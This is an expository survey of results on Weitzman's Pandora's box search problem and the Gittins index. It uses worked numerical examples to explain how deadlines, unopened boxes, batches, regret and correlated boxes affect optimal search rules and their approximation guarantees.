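One of the many proofs of the Gittins index theorem led to the capped-value argument. Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, proved the theorem without an interchange argument, which compares two plans that take the same steps in a different order. He imagines that the gambler pays a charge for every play. The charge for a machine starts at its index, where the gambler can just break even. If the index later falls below the charge, the charge drops to match it and never rises again. Weber calls this the prevailing charge, and it always equals the lowest index the machine has had so far.

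A gambler's expected winnings are never more than the total he expects to pay in these charges. This requires the machines to be independent, because otherwise he might use the results of one to pick profitable moments for playing another.

Each machine's charges can only fall, and they depend only on that machine's own states. Since the gambler discounts later payments, the total he pays is greatest if he always plays the machine with the highest charge. If one machine's charges are 10, 10 and 9 and another's are 20, 15 and 7, the total is greatest when he pays them in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7. If he always plays the machine with the highest index, he pays the charges in this order and also breaks even, so his winnings are as large as they can be.

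A box has index z before the searcher opens it and X afterwards. The lowest index between the closed and taken states is therefore the capped value, the smaller of z and X. Kleinberg and colleagues say they combined ideas from Weber and from Olszewski and Weber. Beyhaghi and Cai add that Armstrong, and Choi and colleagues, found the same reduction independently.

Scully and Terenin prove the general theorem by guessing the value of the problem and checking the guess against the recursive equation. For boxes, they guess that V(S, M) equals the expected maximum of the record M and the capped values of the closed boxes.

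To check the guess, suppose a closed box has value X, cost c and reservation value z. Let Y be the larger of the record and the highest capped value among the other closed boxes. If the guess is right for the position after opening the box, opening it is worth −c + E[max(X, Y)]. We compare this with E[max(K, Y)], the guess for the present position.

When Y is no higher than z, opening the box is worth the guessed value, because the cost cancels the average amount by which X exceeds z. When Y is above z, opening the box is worth less than that, because the average amount by which X exceeds Y is smaller than the cost. Opening the box therefore achieves the guessed value only if Y can never be above z. For that, the box must have the highest reservation value and the record must not exceed it, which are the conditions under which Pandora's rule allows the searcher to open it. The comparison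 requires X and Y to be independent, because the cost must equal the average amount by which X exceeds z whatever the value of Y.

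## Assumptions other than independence

Pandora's rule also relies on assumptions other than independence, each of which can fail while the boxes stay independent. The searcher may open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time and in any order. She must open a box before she can take it, she benefits only from her best find, and she knows every box's distribution.

### A limit on openings

If the research department may develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth more on its own, even though omega has the higher reservation value. When the number of boxes the searcher may open is limited, opening one takes away a chance to open another. A reservation value doesn't account for that lost chance because it is calculated from one box alone.

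Deadlines cause the same problem. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes, where the searcher can open the first only in round one. The first box costs 0.9 to open and holds 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The second costs 0.89 and holds 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Their reservation values are 1 and 1.1, so Pandora's rule starts with the second box, misses the first and earns 0.11 on average. Opening the first box instead earns 1 on average. As the top prize becomes larger and rarer, the rule's average payoff falls towards zero as a share of the best possible average payoff.

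A limit can also make an adaptive order necessary. Suppose boxes are free to open, but the searcher can open only k of them, where k is large. Some are modest boxes that may hold a prize of 1, and k of these would contain about two prizes on average. The others are long shots that may hold a prize of k, and opening k of these is worth 0.65 on average. She should open modest boxes until she finds a 1 and then switch to the long shots, because a second 1 would add nothing. This plan is worth 1.22 on average. The best plan with an order fixed in advance is worth 0.95, less than 78 per cent as much. Pandora's rule yields only 0.65, because the reservation value of a free box is the most it could hold, so the searcher opens only long shots.

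Qin and colleagues replace Weitzman's rule with one that always earns at least half as much as the best policy. For a given level t, each box's score is the average amount by which its capped value exceeds t. Among the sets of boxes that the searcher has time to open, the rule selects the one with the highest total score. This total falls as t rises, so it equals t at exactly one level. Using that level, the searcher opens the boxes in the selected set in order of their deadlines and takes the first value above t.

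The capped value of the box a searcher takes is at most t plus the total excess over t in the boxes she opens. That excess is at most t on average, so no policy can earn more than 2t. Let p be the probability that some box in the chosen set exceeds t. The rule collects t with probability p. It also reaches each box with probability at least 1 − p, and collects that box's score when it does. It therefore earns at least pt + (1 − p)t = t, which is at least half of what any policy can earn.

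For the research department with one opening, t is 31.25. Alpha scores 31.25 and omega 21.75, so the rule correctly picks alpha. The best previous guarantee for boxes with deadlines was about a quarter. The new rule never goes back to an earlier box, and no rule with that restriction can guarantee more than half of what a searcher with recall can earn.

### Taking a box unopened

A student with several university offers can accept one without visiting the campus. Doval (2018) asks how this possibility changes the search in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. In her example, school A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Visiting either school costs 0.25, and the fallback is worth 0.

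The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B. Under Pandora's rule the student visits A, stops if it is worth 5 and otherwise visits B, which gives her 2.5625 on average. But she can do better by visiting B first. If B is worth nothing, she accepts A unseen: A is certain to be better than nothing, so a visit could not change her mind. If B is worth 3, she visits A and picks the better school. This plan is worth

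−0.25 + ½ × 2.5 + ½ × (−0.25 + ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 3) = 2.625

If she inspected A first, she would lose the chance to save its inspection cost by accepting it unseen. She could not save B's inspection cost this way instead, because B is too risky.

The capped-value proof fails here because it assumes that the searcher can't take a box she hasn't opened. When she can, she sometimes receives the part of a value above z without having paid to open the box, and her result can exceed the expected highest capped value, which is 2.5625 here. The Gittins index theorem doesn't apply either. As Scully and Terenin explain, it covers processes that the decision-maker can only move forward or leave alone, whereas the searcher can now either open a closed box or take it unopened.

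Doval therefore gives each box a second number, the backup value b, at which the searcher is indifferent between opening the box and taking it unopened:

c = E[max(b − X, 0)]

For school A, b is 2. If A is the only closed box, the student accepts it unseen when her record is at most 2, visits it when her record is between 2 and 4, and keeps her record when it is 4 or more. Visiting is worthwhile only in the middle range, where it is likely enough to change her choice.

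With more boxes, these two numbers no longer determine the best order, which can depend on what the searcher finds. Doval adds a school C with a small chance of being worth 10, which the student should visit first. If C is worthless, she should visit B next, as before. If C is worth 1.5, Doval has her visit A next. The two orders tie at exactly 1.5, but A is strictly better at a slightly higher value. Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Pandora's Boxes*, show that the best order can depend on earlier finds even when every box has only two possible values.

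Doval also finds conditions under which much of Pandora's rule remains optimal. Once the record is at least as high as the backup value of every closed box, the option of taking a box unopened is worthless, and the searcher should follow the rule from then on. She should also follow it from the start, until only one box is left, if boxes with higher reservation values always have lower backup values. This holds, for example, when all boxes cost the same to open and one can rank them so that each is a mean-preserving spread of the next. The riskier of any two boxes is then better to open but worse to take unopened. Schools A and B fail this condition because A has both the higher reservation value and the higher backup value (B's backup value is 0.5).

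She solves one further case, in which all boxes cost the same and each holds either its own high prize or a low prize common to all. Here it can be better to set aside the box with the highest reservation value and search the others, treating its average prize as the fallback. The searcher does this only to try boxes with larger but less likely prizes. To decide when to do it, the searcher has to calculate the value of continuing, and no two numbers per box are enough to determine that value.

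No fast method is likely to solve the general problem. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if every box holds 0, ½ or 1, though it is easy if every box holds only 0 or 1. They show that a method that always finds the best order could also solve the standard hard problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

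Fu and colleagues and, independently, Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, showed that the best policy still has a simple form. The searcher starts by opening boxes in a fixed order, with a threshold at each step. If the record passes the threshold, she switches to Pandora's rule for the remaining boxes and never takes one unopened. If the record never passes a threshold, she takes a box chosen in advance, without opening it. The student's plan has this form, since she switches to Pandora's rule if B contains 3 and takes A unopened if B contains 0. The hard part is finding the order in which to open boxes before the switch.

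Both pairs of results also include a method that comes as close to the best payoff as one likes, although the amount of calculation grows quickly with the precision required. Among simpler plans, the better of Pandora's rule and taking the box with the highest average unopened earns at least half of the best payoff. A searcher can also choose in advance at most one box that she will not open but may still take, and apply Pandora's rule to the others. With n boxes there are n + 1 such plans, and Beyhaghi and Cai prove that the best of them earns at least 80 per cent of the best payoff. For schools A and B, the best of these plans is Pandora's rule itself, which earns 98 per cent.

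*Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) gives a method that avoids comparing these plans. The searcher must buy one item and wants to minimize its price plus her inspection costs. For each item, she chooses at random whether to require an inspection before buying it or never to inspect it, with a probability calculated from that item alone. She then follows Pandora's rule. Her expected total is at most a third above the lowest possible one, and the method extends to buyers who need a set of items.

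### When more than the best find counts

A student who tries several subjects before choosing a major also benefits from courses in the subjects she does not choose. Weitzman suspected that collecting part of the reward during the search "could negate Pandora's rule in extreme cases", but did not pursue the point. Olszewski and Weber examine how far one can extend the rule to such payoffs in *A More General Pandora Rule?*.

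One generalization of Weitzman's problem lets the final payoff u depend on all the values the searcher has found. The payoff must not depend on the order of the values, must not fall when a value rises, and must rise less from an improvement in one value when the others are higher. A box's generalized reservation value is the smallest value that, if added to the finds, would make stopping immediately as good as opening the box and then stopping. This reservation value can change with every discovery. Under the generalized rule, the searcher opens the box with the highest reservation value and stops when no box has one above zero.

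Their theorem is mostly negative. If this rule is optimal for every choice of costs and distributions, the payoff must have the form

u(best find) − g(best find) + sum of g(x) over all finds x

for some function g. The searcher then receives g(x) from every box she opens and something extra from the best one. But a problem of this kind is Weitzman's problem in disguise. One subtracts the average of g(X) from the inspection cost, replaces the value X by u(X) − g(X), and applies the original rule.

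Suppose, for instance, that the research department can sell any technology it does not use, at a fifth of what that technology would save. Then g(x) is 0.2x. Alpha's average resale value is 15.5, so its adjusted cost is 15 − 15.5 = −0.5. The department should develop alpha whatever it finds in omega, because selling alpha would, on average, more than cover the cost of developing it.

The theorem rules out only this generalization, not every index rule. When there are three or more boxes and the searcher's payoff is the sum of her two best finds, the payoff does not have the required form. Before she has found anything, every box worth more than its cost has an infinite generalized reservation value, so the rule can't rank these boxes. Yet Chawla and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Singla that Weitzman's original reservation values still characterize the best policy when the searcher may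 keep up to a fixed number of finds. In a longer working paper, Olszewski and Weber also prove that their own rule is optimal for payoffs that meet a further condition, provided that discoveries never change the ranking of the closed boxes.

### Opening boxes in batches

Laboratories often run several experiments at once and see the results together. In *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026), the searcher opens up to k boxes at a time and pays a setup cost for each batch in addition to the usual fees. Without the setup cost, she would lose nothing by opening boxes one at a time.

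Ranking the boxes by reservation value and batching neighbours is a natural approach, but it can fail completely. Suppose each batch has a setup cost of 10 and can include at most two boxes. One box costs 1 to open and holds 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Another costs 1 and certainly holds 9. Opened alone, they lose 1 and 2 on average. Opened together, they gain 6.1 on average, because the 9 is still available when the first box is empty. Now add a third box that costs 91 and certainly holds 100. Its reservation value lies between those of the other two, so they are no longer neighbours in the ranking, and every batch of neighbours loses money.

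The searcher's alternatives depend on whether she can use a box again. If each opening gives a new, independent draw, as a repeated experiment does, she can still rank whole batches by an index. Dughmi and colleagues show that she should find the batch with the highest reservation value and repeat it until a result exceeds that value.

If the searcher can open each box only once, she may want to choose the next batch after seeing what the previous one contained. In a three-box example, a safe box is worth including only if the first opening has left her with nothing. The adaptive plan earns 2.28, and the best plan with batches fixed in advance earns 2.232. The paper's main structural theorem shows that there is always a fixed division into batches that, when searched by Pandora's rule, earns at least half as much as the best adaptive plan.

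Finding good batches is hard in both versions. When the size limit can vary, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any plan makes a profit, which rules out a fast method that guarantees a fixed share of the optimum. Dughmi and colleagues obtain guarantees only by charging their plans less than the full cost. With reusable boxes, their method matches the true optimum, up to a small error, if the searcher pays only 63 per cent of the method's costs. With single-use boxes, it reaches 52 per cent of the optimum if the searcher pays only 52 per cent of the costs. These guarantees are weaker than those for deadlines or unopened boxes, where the searcher pays in full.

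### Paying in advance for the scope of search

Some searches have a fixed order because each stage gives access to the next. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues, 2020) extends the index to such searches by adjusting each box's reservation value for the boxes that lie behind it. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, the resulting rule is optimal if the boxes form a tree, so that each one becomes available after one particular predecessor. If a box can have several alternative predecessors, even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard to find.

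In *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), access to later stages also costs money. A firm plans up to three stages of oil exploration, each of which costs 10 and yields 100 or nothing with equal probability. Before it starts, it pays 10, 25 or 45 for the right to carry out one, two or three stages. It can add stages later for a further fee.

Suppose the firm has completed two stages. If it has already paid for access to the third, it should continue whenever its record is below 80. If it still has to pay 10 for access, it should continue only if its record is below 60. A firm with a record of 70 should therefore continue if it has paid and stop if it has not. The payment is sunk, but it makes the next stage cheaper for the firm that made it.

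Sonal and colleagues prove that the best policy is a threshold rule with a separate reservation value for each combination of stage and paid scope, and that the threshold rises with the scope. In the oil example, the firm should pay for one stage at first and extend its plan after each failure. This policy is worth 52.5, compared with 42.5 for starting with two stages and 25 for starting with three. Under it, the firm carries out 1.75 stages on average. With other costs and rewards, a firm may do better to buy a wide scope, even if it expects not to use all of it.

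### Unknown distributions and regret

A searcher who does not know the distributions can't calculate reservation values. If she has beliefs about what the distributions might be, she can learn from each box, but that makes the boxes correlated. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) studies a searcher who has no such beliefs. She knows only the inspection costs and that each box holds either a prize R or nothing. She aims to minimize her greatest possible regret, the gap between her result and that of someone who knew the contents from the start.

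With one box that costs c to open and may hold a prize R, the searcher can regret opening it in vain, a loss of c, or leaving the prize behind, a loss of R − c. She equalizes her expected regret in the two cases by opening the box with probability (R − c)/R. If the prize is 100 and the cost is 20, she opens the box 80 per cent of the time, and her expected regret is 16 whether or not the prize is there.

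With several boxes, the worst case for the searcher is a single prize in an unknown place, or no prize at all. Removing every prize except the one that costs least to reach doesn't change the informed person's result and can only make the searcher's search longer. She therefore plans as if there is at most one prize. She ranks boxes by the probability of finding it per unit of cost, but she may continue when Pandora's rule would stop.

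Auster and Che use this to explain choice overload, the finding that people sometimes choose nothing when they have more options. For a searcher with known distributions, an extra box can never hurt, since she can ignore it. For the regret-minimizer it adds a place where the prize might be. The authors prove that, as long as each successive cost exceeds the last by no more than the previous step, adding a box that isn't the cheapest never makes her more likely to start searching. When n boxes have almost the same cost c and R is greater than (n + 1)c/2, she starts with a probability close to

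(R − c) / (R + (n − 1)c/2)

With a prize of 100 and costs near 20, that is 73 per cent for two boxes and 47 per cent for eight. With ten boxes, R falls below the limit and she almost never starts, because she doesn't know which box to open first. This happens even though the prize is certain to be in one of the boxes in the worst case she considers. A clear difference in costs between the boxes can get her to start searching, even if it makes every box more expensive.

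This fits a well-known experiment in which shoppers bought jam less often from a display of 24 varieties than from one of 6. But reviews of the evidence find that choice overload appears only in some settings, and economists have other explanations, such as what shoppers infer from the range on offer. The result also depends on measuring regret against a demanding standard, an informed person who goes straight to the prize however many boxes there are. Auster and Che find the same effect for boxes with equal costs when the searcher knows that the values are independent and identically distributed, so the result does not depend on correlation.

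### Where an index survives

In most of these results, an index policy remains optimal when there is only one way to proceed with each closed box, branch or batch, and doing so does not change the opportunities elsewhere.

| Change | Index | What the searcher can use |
|---|---|---|
| Access in the form of a tree | Kept | One number per box, adjusted for the boxes behind it |
| Batches of reusable boxes | Kept | One number per batch |
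| Adding up a fixed number of finds | Kept | Weitzman's reservation values |
| Taking a box unopened | Kept under conditions | Pandora's rule until the last box, if higher reservation values go with lower backup values |
| Payoff from all finds | Kept under conditions | Pandora's rule with adjusted costs and values, if the payoff has the required form |
| Limited openings or deadlines | Lost | A threshold rule that earns at least half of the optimum |
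| Batches of single-use boxes | Lost | Fixed batches that earn at least half of the optimum |
| Prepaid scope | Lost | A threshold for each stage and scope |
| Unknown distributions and regret | Lost for stopping | An order based on cost, with random stopping |

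## When one box carries news about another

Correlation can make Pandora's rule suboptimal even when all the rule's other assumptions hold, as an example with three boxes shows. A prize of 10 is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the other box is empty. Each costs 3 to open. A third box, S, costs 1.2 to open and holds 1 if the prize is in A and 0 if it is in B. The fallback is 0.

Taken alone, A and B each have a reservation value of 4. For S, the equation is 1.2 = 0.5 − z, so its reservation value is −0.7. Since this is below the fallback, a searcher who follows Pandora's rule never opens S. She starts with A, say, and if A is empty she knows that the prize is in B. Her plan is worth

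−3 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−3 + 10) = 5.5

If she opens S first, she learns where the prize is and pays for only one more box. That plan is worth −1.2 − 3 + 10 = 5.8.

She never keeps what she finds in S, but half the time opening it saves her the fee of 3 for opening the wrong box. The average saving is 1.5, so she should open S first whenever it costs less than that. A reservation value leaves out this saving because it counts only what a box's own contents could add to the record.

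S also helps only if she can look inside it before choosing the next box. If she had to fix the order S, A, B in advance and could decide only when to stop, she would open A needlessly whenever the prize was in B. That plan would be worth 4.3, and she would do better to leave S out. With independent boxes she loses nothing by fixing the order beforehand, but here the best order depends on what she finds in S, with A next after a 1 and B next after a 0.

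She can't fix the rule by recalculating the reservation values after each discovery. S has the lowest reservation value at the start, so she would still begin with A or B.

### Weitzman's remarks on correlation

Weitzman noted that his model leaves out learning about correlated rewards. Without independence, he wrote, the best strategy "could be very complicated", because the searcher would learn about the other boxes each time she opened one. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, she should prefer a box whose value is highly correlated with others, since opening it brings a "positive informational externality". But he doubted that anyone could turn this into a simple rule except in the most elementary cases. Sato and Shirakawa (2026) still assume independent boxes, saying they could not otherwise derive the searcher's best strategy.

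Correlation can change the optimal order even with only two boxes. *Pandora's Box Problem with Correlations* (Bizzarri and Lomys, 2024) studies two boxes that cost the same, where the first is at least as likely as the second to reach any given value. If the boxes were independent, starting with the first would be optimal. The following example, in which each box costs 2, satisfies the paper's conditions for starting with the second.

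| Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.3 |

Both boxes hold 10 with probability 0.2, but box 1 is less likely to be empty. Starting with box 1 is worth 4.2. If the searcher finds 6 there, she stops, because a 40 per cent chance of gaining 4 more is worth less than the fee. She therefore never finds the 10 in box 2. Starting with box 2 is worth 4.6. If she finds it empty, she knows that box 1 holds 6 or 10 and opens it. She ends up with 10 in 40 per cent of cases instead of 20 per cent, but pays a second fee in 50 per cent of cases instead of 30 per cent.

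Bizzarri and Lomys also prove that this cannot happen if both boxes can hold only the same two values. The searcher should then start with the better box, however the two are correlated. For example, suppose she would open the second box after finding a low value in the first, whichever box she starts with. She then finds a high value whenever there is one, and starting with the better box makes her less likely to have to pay to open both.

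### An unknown common distribution

Boxes can also be correlated because the searcher does not know how good they are in general. Weitzman refers readers to Michael Rothschild's *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (1974), which studies this problem for a shopper facing identical sellers. Even if sellers set their prices independently, each price the shopper sees changes what she expects from the next seller. A high price suggests that prices are high everywhere, so she may then accept a price she would have refused at the start.

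Kenneth Burdett and Tara Vishwanath applied this idea to job seekers in *Declining Reservation Wages and Learning* (1988). Their job seeker can't return to an offer she has refused. If she is still searching, she has seen only offers that were too low to accept, and these lower her opinion of the market. Her threshold therefore tends to fall the longer she is out of work. In McCall's model, where she knows the wage distribution, the threshold stays the same.

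Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, points out that Rothschild's shopper had no recall either. Adam gives the searcher recall and lets her choose among boxes of several colours. Boxes of the same colour share a distribution that she doesn't know, and she learns about it from each one she opens. She learns nothing about one colour by opening boxes of another. At every step she can calculate a reservation value for each colour by applying the usual formula to her current beliefs.

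In one of Adam's examples, every box costs 0.1 to open and holds either 1 or nothing. The searcher initially believes that a red box holds 1 with probability 0.5 and a green box with probability 0.3. After opening r boxes of a colour, she puts weight r/(1 + r) on their results and the rest on her initial belief. The reservation values start at 0.8 for red and 0.67 for green. Each empty red box lowers the red value by 0.2, and each empty green box lowers the green value by 0.33.

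If every box she opens is empty, she opens boxes in the order red, green, red, red, green, red and then gives up, even if many are left. A searcher who knew the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3 would open all the red boxes and then all the green ones before giving up.

### When recalculating is enough

Adam proves that Pandora's rule with recalculated reservation values is optimal if, after the searcher opens a box, the new reservation value for that colour is no higher than the larger of the old one and the value she has just found. A good find may therefore raise her opinion of a colour, but not so much that she would rather open another box of that colour than stop and take the find.

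The condition makes it safe to stop, because once the record is above every reservation value, it will stay above them whatever the searcher finds next. The order is also right. The boxes of each colour are like a stack in which reservation values fall from top to bottom, and she learns the reservation value of the next box only by opening the one above it. But Pandora's rule requires her to know only which unopened box has the highest reservation value, and that box is always at the top of some stack.

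This result limits Weitzman's guess about informative boxes. Suppose one blue box and many orange boxes all have the same reservation value, and the searcher can learn about the unopened orange boxes only by opening an orange one. Adam shows that she may still start with either color. If she starts with an orange box and it disappoints her, the other orange boxes look worse, so she opens the blue one next, and if she starts with the blue box and is disappointed, she opens an orange one next. Either way, she has opened the same two boxes before the news about orange boxes can affect her choice.

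Several ways of learning meet the condition. The best known is Bayesian learning with a Dirichlet prior, in which the searcher starts with a tally of imaginary finds and adds each real one to it. Finding a 60 then makes another 60 more likely and every other value less likely. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019) describes a fairly general assumption behind such rules, which is that values above the best one found so far must become less likely.

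Adam's condition excludes some ordinary kinds of learning, including the textbook Bayesian case in which values follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean. Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, call the condition strong and note that simple stopping rules can fail in this case. Suppose each box costs 1 to open and values have a standard deviation of 10. The searcher's estimate of the mean is 50, and her uncertainty about it also has a standard deviation of 10. Her reservation value is then 65.3. If she finds a 60, her estimate of the mean rises to 55 and her reservation value rises to 67.4, which is above both the old reservation value and the find.

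### Good news that keeps a search going

The rule can fail for a job seeker in an unfamiliar town. The town is equally likely to be poor or rich. If it is poor, every offer is worth 2; if it is rich, each offer is equally likely to be worth 5 or 10. Each application costs 1, there are plenty of employers, and she can return to any earlier offer.

If she has no job and her first offer is worth 2, she knows the town is poor and accepts. If the offer is worth 5, she knows the town is rich. Her reservation value is then 8, so she refuses and keeps searching. No threshold rule can produce this behavior, because under such a rule anyone who accepts a 2 would also accept a 5.

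Now suppose she already has a job worth 6.5. Her reservation value for an application is 6, so according to the recalculated rule she should not search. But applying is worth

−1 + ½ × 6.5 + ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 8 = 6.75

The 8 is what further search is worth to her if she gets an offer of 5 and knows the town is rich. If she had to stop after one application, applying would be worth only 6.375. Applying is worthwhile because a low offer can still be good news, and the reservation value leaves out what she can do with that news.

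Lehrer and Li separate two effects of opening a box. It can raise the best prize found so far, which makes another box less attractive. It can also reveal something about another box's prize, which can make that box more or less attractive. Looking one step ahead is enough to search optimally if the two effects together never make another box more attractive.

Hiding poor results can provably make the simple rule optimal when there are two possible distributions that meet fairly mild conditions. Suppose the job seeker learns only whether an offer is better than her present job. She can no longer tell an offer of 5 from an offer of 2, so every failed application makes a rich town seem less likely. She is then right to stay in her job and not search, as the simple rule says, but she is worse off, with 6.5 instead of 6.75.

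### Products with a common feature

Adam's theorem does not cover news that passes between colours. Ke and Lin (2020), in *Informational Complementarity*, solve a problem of this kind in which a shopper considers two electric cars. Each car's value to her has three parts: a known part that includes the price, an uncertain part common to both cars, such as how well electric driving suits her, and an uncertain part specific to that car. Inspecting one car reveals both of its uncertain parts. Only the other car's specific part is then unknown, so Pandora's rule applies to the rest of her search.

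If she inspects anything, she should start with the car she expects to like better. Correlation changes whether she should start at all. Suppose each uncertain part is +1 or −1 with equal probability, inspecting a car costs 0.5, and the known part is −0.2 for both cars. Buying nothing is worth 0. If there were only one car, it would be worth buying only when both uncertain parts were good, and inspecting it would lose her 0.05 on average:

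−0.5 + ¼ × 1.8 = −0.05

With two cars, she can inspect the second when the first reveals a good common part but a bad part of its own. Inspecting the second car then brings an average gain of 0.4 after costs. This happens a quarter of the time, so it adds 0.1 and raises the value of the search to 0.05. With independent boxes, two options that are not worth inspecting separately can never be worth inspecting together.

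If the second car were too expensive for her to consider, she would not inspect the first one either. A lower price for a BMW can therefore raise sales of a Mercedes, even though each shopper buys at most one car. Ke and Lin find that this can also happen when the shopper sees only a car's total value and cannot tell the common part from the rest. Bizzarri and Lomys report that Bao, Li and Yu (2022), in *Search with Interdependent Values*, also characterize the best policy when values have a common and an individual part.

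### Branching projects

Some correlated problems still have an index solution. *Branching bandits* (Keller and Oldale, 2003) studies a search for the best outcome among many multistage projects. The projects branch, which makes the payoffs to different actions correlated, but a simple reservation price rule is still optimal. *Branching bandit processes* (1988) found a similar result for slot machines that produce new machines when played. The gambler maximizes discounted earnings by ranking the machine types with a Gittins index.

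Suppose a company can pay 0.6 for a survey that shows whether a region is barren, which it is half the time. If it isn't, the company may drill two wells there, which cost 3 each and independently hold 10 or nothing with equal probability. Before the survey the wells are correlated, since both are worthless if the region is barren. But the company can't drill until it has done the survey, and by then drilling one well reveals nothing about the other.

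The survey and everything it may lead to can therefore have a single reservation value. It is the sure amount z at which the company is indifferent between stopping and paying for the survey. Each well in a good region has a reservation value of 4, so

z = −0.6 + ½ × (¾ × 4 + ¼ × z) + ½ × z

which gives 2.4. The company should open an unrelated box with a reservation value of 3 before it pays for the survey, but it should drill the wells of a region it already knows to be good before opening that box.

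Box S at the start of this section is also a kind of survey, but the searcher can open A or B without opening S, and opening either one reveals what is in the other. She must choose between two sources of the same news, and she cannot tell which to use from a separate number for each box.

### Three kinds of correlation

What the searcher has to remember, apart from her record, depends on how the options are correlated.

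When boxes share an unknown distribution, the searcher needs a tally of the values she has found, but not a record of which box held each one. All the closed boxes of one kind remain equally promising, so what she learns about them can only give her reason to stop or to try another kind.

When the value in one box is a clue to the value in another, the searcher has to remember where she found each value, because finding either box A or box B empty is a reason to open the other. There is no known general solution, so computer scientists have looked for simple rules that come reasonably close to the best result.

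When options lie along a path and neighboring ones have similar values, a discovery is better evidence about nearby options than about distant ones. For example, a company that tries a series of slightly different designs can expect the next one to perform much like the last. If the values follow a Brownian path and the searcher explores it from one end, her expectations about the unexplored options depend only on the latest value. She then needs to remember only that value and the best one she has found so far.

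## How close simple rules come with correlated boxes

When correlation makes the best policy too hard to find, computer scientists look for a simpler policy and prove a limit on how much worse it can be. They choose a benchmark, such as the best plan with a fixed order, and show that the simple policy's average cost is at most a certain multiple of the benchmark's. They call this multiple the approximation ratio. With a ratio of 4, the policy costs at most four times as much as the benchmark on average, whatever the boxes hold and however they are correlated. The researchers also want a method for finding the policy whose running time does not grow too quickly with the number of boxes.

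### Costs instead of profits

The searcher in these results wants to spend as little as possible. Each box holds a price. She pays to open boxes, and when she stops, she also pays the lowest price she has found. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an online shopper who wants a cheap offer but does not want to spend all day looking.

Suppose an item is worth 100 to the shopper. The plan with the lowest total cost then also has the highest profit, so the exact solution is the same whether we count costs or profits. But a policy whose cost is close to the lowest possible can have a profit far below the highest possible. If the best plan costs 90, it leaves a profit of 10. A policy that costs 10 per cent more leaves a profit of 1, and one that costs 20 per cent more makes a loss.

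Chawla and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best profit when boxes are correlated, unless P = NP, which would make many apparently hard problems easy. Their proof uses problems in which even the best plan barely covers its costs.

Some papers on profits therefore prove a weaker bound, such as half of the best plan's reward, minus all of its costs. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee any share of the profit. If the best plan collects 100 and spends 60, its profit is 40, but the bound is 50 − 60 = −10, which is less than the 0 the searcher would get by opening no boxes.

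### Three benchmarks

Chawla and colleagues distinguish three kinds of plan. With a fixed set, the searcher opens the same boxes whatever she finds and takes the lowest price. With a fixed order, she chooses the order in advance but can stop at any point. With a fully adaptive plan, she also chooses each box based on what she has found so far. When the boxes are independent, the best fixed order does as well as any plan, because Pandora's rule is optimal and opens boxes in a fixed order.

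With correlated boxes, the three can differ greatly. Suppose one of 16 boxes, each equally likely, holds a price of 0, and the other 15 each hold a price of 1,000. A seventeenth box holds a price between 1,001 and 1,016, and its last two digits give the number of the box with the 0. Each box costs 1 to open.

- The best fixed set consists of all 16 boxes and costs 16.
- The best fixed order goes through the 16 boxes until the 0 turns up, which costs 8.5 on average.
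- The best adaptive plan opens the seventeenth box and then the right one, which costs 2.

With a thousand boxes instead of 16, the best fixed order would cost about 500 and the adaptive plan would still cost 2. A policy guaranteed to cost at most four times as much as the best fixed order may therefore perform very poorly when some boxes hold clues to others.

The fixed-order benchmark is the true optimum when the boxes are all of one kind and the searcher is unsure only about how good that kind is, because the closed boxes then stay equally promising.

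### First the order, then the stopping rule

Chawla and colleagues were the first to prove a constant ratio for correlated boxes. They split the problem into choosing an order and deciding when to stop.

The order for opening the boxes is chosen using a known problem called min-sum set cover. A scenario specifies the contents of every box, and in this problem each box is either acceptable or useless in a given scenario. The aim is to reach an acceptable box as early as possible, on average over the scenarios. The obvious method is greedy and always opens the box that is acceptable in the most remaining scenarios.

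The greedy method is not always best. Suppose there are ten equally likely scenarios. Box A is acceptable in scenarios 1 to 5, box B in 6 to 10 and box C in 3 to 8. The greedy method starts with C and then needs both A and B to cover the remaining scenarios, so it opens 1.6 boxes on average. Opening A and then B takes an average of 1.5. Feige, Lovász and Tetali proved that the greedy method never opens more than four times as many boxes on average as the best order. *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) confirms that 4 is the best possible ratio for this problem.

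Chawla and colleagues classify each price as either acceptable or useless. To set the cutoff, they solve an easier version of the search problem in which the searcher can open fractions of boxes. The solution gives an average price for each scenario, and a box counts as acceptable in that scenario if its price is at most 5.83 times the average. The greedy order then costs at most 5.83 times as much as the best fixed order, provided the searcher knows when to stop.

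She doesn't know, because she can't tell which scenario she is in. Her problem resembles that of a skier who can rent skis by the day or buy them but doesn't know how long the season will last. If he rents until he has spent the purchase price and then buys, he never pays more than twice what he would have paid had he known the season's length. He can reduce this ratio to 1.58 on average if he picks the day of purchase at random with suitable probabilities. For the searcher, opening another box is like renting for another day, and taking the lowest price so far is like buying. Chawla and colleagues show that the ratio of 1.58 still holds when the purchase price falls over time, as it does when she finds better offers. Multiplying 5.83 by 1.58 gives their overall ratio of 9.22.

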